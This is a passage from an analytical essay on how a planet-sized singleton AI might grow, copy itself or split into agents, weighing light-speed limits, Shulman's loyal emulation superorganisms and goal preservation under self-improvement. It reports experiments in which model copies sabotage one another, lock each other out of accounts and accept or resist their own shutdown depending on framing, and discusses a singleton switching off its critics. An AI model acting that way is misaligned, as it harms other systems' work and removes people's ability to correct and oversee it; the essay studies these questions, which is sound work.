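The factor κ (kappa) depends on which parts exchange signals directly. A signal has to make a round trip along each link within the window, so each link can be at most half the distance a signal travels in that time. If every part has to exchange signals directly with every other, the system can be at most one link wide, and κ is ½. If all parts communicate through a central hub, the system can be two links wide, and κ is 1.

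Signals in the brain travel at around 10 metres per second. With a window of 20 milliseconds, a system can be at most 20 centimetres across with a hub and 10 without one. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so it meets the limit only if it has a hub. With a window of 50 milliseconds, it doesn't need one. For signals at the speed of light and a window of 100 milliseconds, the limits are 30,000 kilometres with a hub and 15,000 without one. An Earth-sized system would be within both limits, while Zeus, at 18,000 kilometres, would need a hub.

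For other layouts, the bound is weaker than it looks. In general, κ is half the largest number of links between any two parts. A chain of 100 links therefore has a κ of 50 and could stretch for 1.5 million kilometres, although a signal would take 5 seconds to travel its length. Each part would influence its neighbours in time, but the two ends wouldn't influence each other until long after the moment was over. Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, avoids this problem with the stricter condition that the slowest round trip between any two parts of the unified system has to fit within the window.

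One objection is that a large mind could have a longer window. Bennett replies that the window can't outlast its ingredients if their persistence is what holds the moment together. Patterns of activity in the cortex last only 10 to 100 milliseconds, so a human moment can't stretch to an hour. This reply is reasonable for brains but much weaker for computers, which can hold a state in memory for as long as they have power. An AI that kept its states fixed for a minute could satisfy the bound across millions of kilometres, though its experiences would be very slow.

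### Reasons to reject the postulates

In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett (2026) defends co-instantiation with evidence from neuroscience. When people consciously see a briefly flashed image, distant areas of the brain synchronise for a moment. This synchrony is missing when they don't see the image, even though local activity is similar. During non-REM sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain produces a strong local response that doesn't spread. Bennett also argues that Arpeggio is too permissive, because with a long enough window and a free choice of ingredients, a river or a galaxy might count as conscious.

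The evidence shows that consciousness goes with coordination between brain areas. But areas that take turns can also be well coordinated, so the evidence doesn't show that every ingredient has to be present at one instant, and Bennett accepts that it doesn't prove his postulate. A moment may feel simultaneous even if the physical processes behind it are spread over time, just as a memory of a long journey doesn't take long to recall. Arpeggio's permissiveness is also a reason to add a further condition, but that condition need not be simultaneity. Bennett's own theory already requires a conscious system to distinguish the effects of its own actions from other events, which a river doesn't do.

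Relativity adds a further difficulty. Events on opposite sides of Zeus that are simultaneous for one observer happen about 6 microseconds apart for another who passes at 30 kilometres a second. The machine's nodes complete 6 million steps in that time. Bennett could use the machine's own frame of reference, but it isn't clear why experience should depend on that choice.

The argument for requiring two-way exchange is that two distant neurons may happen to be in the right states at the same instant without belonging to one experience. This is a good reason to require some causal connection, but not necessarily a reply within the same time window. If a central part broadcasts information to all the others, they might share an experience of it without replying. The sphere could then be twice as wide as the hub limit allows, because signals would only have to travel outwards. Some researchers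 also doubt that a conscious mind has to combine everything it experiences, as the dispute over split-brain patients showed.

Bennett supports the bound with a simulation in which integration collapses near the predicted size, even when messages suffer small random delays. But the simulation counts a moment as unified only if every required exchange finishes in time, so it assumes the second postulate and can't test it. Bennett proposes a better test, which would look for moments when all the ingredients occur but never all at once. If a measure of unity, such as a person's own report, stayed the same at those moments, co-instantiation would be wrong for that measure.

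If both postulates are right, size is not the main obstacle for today's AI, because a data centre is about 100 metres across, far below the limit. But its chips may process the ingredients of a moment one after another, so that those ingredients are never all active at once. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Bennett suggested that contemporary computers can't host consciousness at all. The March version says only that a conventional system may fail to activate enough parts together. That depends on whether a value held in memory counts as present while the chip works on something else. If it does, an ordinary computer might meet the requirement.

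A planet-sized AI could also have a conscious core much smaller than itself. Sendall points out that some theories need only a compact set of parts for unity, and the size of the surrounding machine would hardly affect that set. Bennett describes a combination of humans and AIs that exceeds his limit as "a bigger committee" rather than a bigger mind. He may be right about its experience, but if the committee can decide within 60 milliseconds which half of a planet to shut down, it is still one agent for that decision.

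## Whether a singleton would grow, copy itself or divide

An AI that owned a planet's worth of computers could enlarge its own network, run billions of copies of itself, or set up separate agents that work independently. Physics limits all three options, but the choice also depends heavily on what the AI wants and whether it can trust the minds it creates to want the same.

### A few fast minds

One argument for growth concerns brain emulations, which are programs that would reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. It has four premises:

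1. Serial work is worth the most, so one faster mind is better than many slow ones.
2. At first, an emulation has room for every available processor. A brain has nearly 100 billion neurons and a large data centre perhaps 100,000 processors, so each new processor makes the emulation faster.
3. A few very fast minds will work out how to add neurons to themselves before further processors stop helping.
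4. A larger brain has room for more processors.

If all this is true, a crowd is never the best use of the hardware. A thousand people at normal speed would each have to learn the problem, while one person running a thousand times faster would learn it once. *New report*, an outline of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a team of thousands of people who voted on each move. The match is weak evidence because Kasparov was also a far better player than most of the voters.

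The argument's most doubtful assumption is that extra processors keep making the emulation faster. Suppose each processor simulates a small cube of brain and exchanges signals with the processors simulating neighbouring cubes. If the cubes are half as wide, each processor has an eighth of the neurons but a quarter of the surface, so it exchanges twice as many signals per neuron. Eventually the processors spend most of their time waiting for signals. Some regions might exchange so few signals that the waiting doesn't matter, but those regions would be close to being separate minds.

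Current language models reach this point early. On 128 chips, Llama 3.1 405B would already spend much of its time waiting, and a data centre with 100,000 chips could hold about 780 such groups. From the start, an AI of this kind has more hardware than one line of thought can use. A larger network could use more chips, but it would take longer over each token, so growth doesn't restore the speed that the argument depends on. A better reason to grow is that a larger network might notice things that no number of smaller ones would.

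### Splitting into separate agents

The argument for federation begins with the same limits. The speed of light and the size of atoms cap the speed of a single line of thought. An AI can run several lines side by side, but if each has to keep up with all the others, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of lines. Ten lines need 45 links, and a million need about 500 billion. Past some size, the argument goes, an AI can expand only by splitting into agents that work independently. These agents might start with the same knowledge and intentions, and might merge again later.

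However, a large system rarely needs to link every part to every other. A million processes could work in groups of 100, each with a coordinator. If the coordinators are grouped the same way, three levels of them can connect the whole system with only about a million links. Messages then take longer to arrive, and coordinators lose some of the detail when they summarise.

The limits mean that a very large AI needs parts that can work alone for long periods, but not that those parts must be separate agents. That depends on what each part is trying to achieve. If the parts develop their own aims, the AI has the same problem with them that people now have with AI, which is how to get other minds to pursue the intended goals.

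### Shulman's superorganisms

Copies of a single mind might avoid this problem. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. His talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extends the argument to intelligent programs in general.

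Superorganisms gain their advantage from copying and deleting emulations freely. An owner could save an emulation's state when it is most alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. The owner could also teach a thousand copies in a thousand different ways, keep the one that learned best and delete the rest. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would resist deletion, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of computer time, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else.

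The same method could keep the copies' aims stable. Testers could examine a saved state as thoroughly as they liked, and every copy made from it would start with the loyalties they had found. Each copy would accept deletion after a short time, before experience could change its aims. Shulman thinks such copies could staff a uniform army, bureaucracy and police force. Rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams that they regularly reset to saved states. Many superorganisms could combine into a singleton this way.

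An AI that is already a singleton has no competitors, but it would still want its copies to stay loyal. It could reset them before their aims change, which is easy with today's language models because each new conversation normally starts from the same weights. A reset copy loses whatever it learned on the job, though. It can read notes that earlier copies left, but the notes might also pass on whatever changed those copies' aims.

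In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would achieve so much. Evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty in small units, such as a single body or a team, but much less in large ones. Agents with the same values can still coordinate badly. A group that always returns to one template may also innovate less, because the mind that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist, and specialised copies may be hard to merge. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could even agree before its creation to end its life when it could no longer pay for its computer time.

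Anthropic's group-decision experiment supports part of this, since copies that all wanted the right answer often voted for the wrong one. But the history of firms and nations is a poor guide to how far loyalty can spread, because no firm has been able to copy its most trusted employee. Hanson accepts that copies of the same trained worker would agree on values more easily, though he sees no reason to expect this to unite a whole civilisation.

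### Same weights, different aims

Copies with identical weights can have different aims, even at the moment of copying. The copies in Rotterdam and Singapore share an aim if both want every port to run safely. But if each wants its own port to move the most containers, they are rivals, even though the same sentence describes both their aims.

The same difficulty arises with survival, because it isn't obvious what an AI should count as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that trained models to understand "I" in five ways, including as the weights, a single running instance and the whole model family. A copy that identifies with its weights loses little when someone deletes it, provided other copies remain, but one that identifies with its running instance loses everything. Shulman's resets would give the second kind of copy a reason to resist.

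In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested how models treat their copies. In a fictional economy, each instance paid 10 credits a round for upkeep and shut down if its balance fell below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if this gave 10,000 extra credits to another instance described as its "continuation". It almost never accepted when the prompt called that instance a "fork", although both prompts described the other instance as having an exact duplicate of Sol's context.

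Claude Fable 5.1 was willing to shut down so that almost any other model could continue, whether or not it was a copy. It was less willing to do so for a model that would spend spare credits on video games. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter these choices, so the results may not predict behaviour elsewhere. But a superorganism needs loyalty that doesn't depend on which of two words describes a copy, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show such loyalty in this test.

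Perrault and Wilder also distinguish two reasons why copies might cooperate. Some may care about the group itself, while others may help only because they expect the rest to pursue the same goals. Both kinds behave the same way until the copies' interests diverge, and then only those that care about the group keep cooperating. A singleton could therefore misjudge its copies' motives even after watching them work well together for years.

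In an experiment by Anthropic, instances of the same Claude model sabotaged one another when their instructions conflicted. Three instances each had to rewrite the same server program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

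The experiment shows that a copy's goal can come largely from its context. A careful singleton wouldn't give its copies such instructions, but their contexts would still drift apart during ordinary work. Weights alone may not even determine the goals a model states. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models with further training on a narrow set of examples contradicted themselves when researchers sampled several answers about their goals. Those models were unusual and the finding concerns only their statements. A well-trained AI might be much more consistent.

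### Trusting a smarter successor

An exact copy at least starts with the original's trained habits, but an enlarged AI may lose them in further training. Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that improved AIs would threaten their originals just as smarter-than-human AIs threaten people. The usual case for fearing AI is that it's hard to give a mind the aims you intend, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any aim, and that many aims give a capable agent reasons to seek power. This applies equally when the creator is an AI. Salib concludes that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to.

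An AI can't avoid the problem of differing goals by changing itself instead of building a separate successor. On the Alignment Forum, petersalib points out that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it wouldn't agree to change back.

In theory, a rational AI would try to preserve its aims. Suppose the AI at the ports wants safe lifts and considers changing itself to want only fast ones. It judges the change by its present aim, expects more accidents and decides against it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites formal results of this kind from 2016 and notes that they hold only under certain conditions and for idealised agents.

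Checking that a proposed successor has the same aims is harder. If the AI could predict every decision the successor would make, the successor would be no smarter than the AI, so the AI has to trust some reasoning that it can't fully follow. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 with agents that act only on what they can prove to be safe. Before building a successor that uses the same rules of proof, such an agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. In the simplest version of the problem, each agent can therefore approve only successors with weaker rules of proof than its own.

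A real AI would probably settle for strong evidence, instead of proof, that a successor would keep its goals. *does the hardness of ai alignment undermine foom* argues that an AI could gather such evidence by inspecting itself and experimenting on copies, far more easily than people can study their own minds. The AI might also accept some risk to its goals in exchange for more power. Suppose an AI with rivals expects to achieve 40% of what it wants if it stays as it is. A successor has a 90% chance of keeping the AI's aims and achieving all of them, and would otherwise achieve none. Building the successor is the better bet because it raises the expected figure to 90%.

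The same calculation can lead a singleton to the opposite choice. If it could achieve 95% of what it wants by working more slowly, a 10% risk of losing everything wouldn't be worth taking. A singleton also escapes the pressure of competition. Among competing AIs, if 99 out of 100 refuse to build a successor they can't trust, the hundredth may build one and overtake the rest. Salib's argument is therefore most convincing for an AI with no rivals, unless it expects to meet one later.

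Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing among the stated values, even after more than 100 revisions in one GPT-4o run. This is only mildly reassuring, because Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, not how the models behaved. The weights also stayed the same throughout, so each revision came from the same trained network, whereas growth would change the network itself.

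### Thirty copies, one mistake

Copying avoids the risks of further training, but it reproduces the original's mistakes. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on the same game-building task, and 18 created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

The same tendency that gives agents a harmless shared taste in titles can bring down a whole system. When Anthropic's agents had to manage jobs on a system of limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their contexts will differ.

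Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much copies share their errors. They gave 15 open models more than 500 questions that people can answer only by rough estimation. If some copies guess too high and others too low, averaging cancels much of the error. If they all guess too high, it doesn't help. The value of N copies is

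effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in a model's errors that comes from mistakes common to all its answers to a question. The median model had a ρ of 0.906, so 30 copies were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced a single copy's error by a median of only 1.7%. With unbiased and independent errors, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

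Three rounds of debate cut the spread of the copies' answers by 93% but hardly changed the error they shared. A singleton would therefore learn very little from finding that a million of its copies agreed.

Running several different networks had limited benefit. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model alone. Different models often made the same mistakes, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. The largest model tested had 72 billion weights, so stronger models might do better. But a singleton that trained all its networks on the same records could easily have the same problem.

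Copies can help one another more when their work can be checked. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) finds that extra samples from one model often reinforce the same wrong answer, but notes that a copy with a correct step can present an argument for others to verify. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could use Lean to reject a bad proof, no matter how many of them accepted it, but most decisions about how to run a planet have no similar check.

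Copies of one mind would share its blind spots, so a billion copies would be a much weaker check on one another than a billion people. This is no reason to prefer one large mind to many copies, since a single mind with the same blind spot would make the same mistake. In a world with a singleton, there may also be nobody outside it with the power to correct its mistakes.

### Whether one mind can supply its own variety

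A singleton would therefore need to try things it wouldn't normally try. In science and business, this happens without a plan because people disagree and pursue their own ideas.

There are good reasons to think one mind could do the same deliberately. A computer can easily produce random variation. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II by having one central program run a league in which many versions with different strategies competed. A central mind could also record every failed attempt so that explorers wouldn't repeat one another's work. Large companies often struggle to develop products that would compete with their own, partly because their managers have conflicting interests, which copies with shared aims wouldn't have.

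Many good ideas look bad at first, so the AI has to support some projects that its own judgement rejects. But it uses the same judgement to decide which projects to stop. If it wrongly dismisses a whole class of ideas, every explorer it creates may avoid them. To reduce this risk, the AI could guarantee some projects resources for years, or use several judges with different standards. But judges with the same weights may make the same mistakes, and judges who differ enough to be useful may also disagree about what the AI should want.

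*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the picture of a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Later, writing and bureaucracy created systems that could do more than any member understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

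They also cite research on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' reasoning text contains debates between distinct perspectives, including questions and corrections. Evans and colleagues report that encouraging such debate increased accuracy, and that training the models only to answer correctly made it more common.

But these debates happen inside one network with one context, so they are better evidence that a single mind can contain a society than that intelligence needs many minds. The historical argument is also less convincing for AI, which has options our ancestors lacked. They couldn't enlarge their brains at will or copy them, so cooperation was their main way to achieve more.

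Evans and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. An internal debate can't expose a mistake that all its participants share. An outsider that has learned from different experience might catch it, though only if it is free to disagree and its objections can affect the decision. A singleton could create such critics, but it could also switch them off whenever it became sure they were wrong.

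Shulman's method of keeping copies loyal makes this harder. Resetting them removes unwanted changes in their aims, but also the odd habits and hunches that might lead to new ideas. Ideally, the copy in Singapore could spend a year developing its own way of judging cracks while its aims stayed fixed. Hanson doubts that a large mind's values are so easy to separate from the rest of it. If he is right, a singleton can't have much variety without some risk that its parts will come to want different things.
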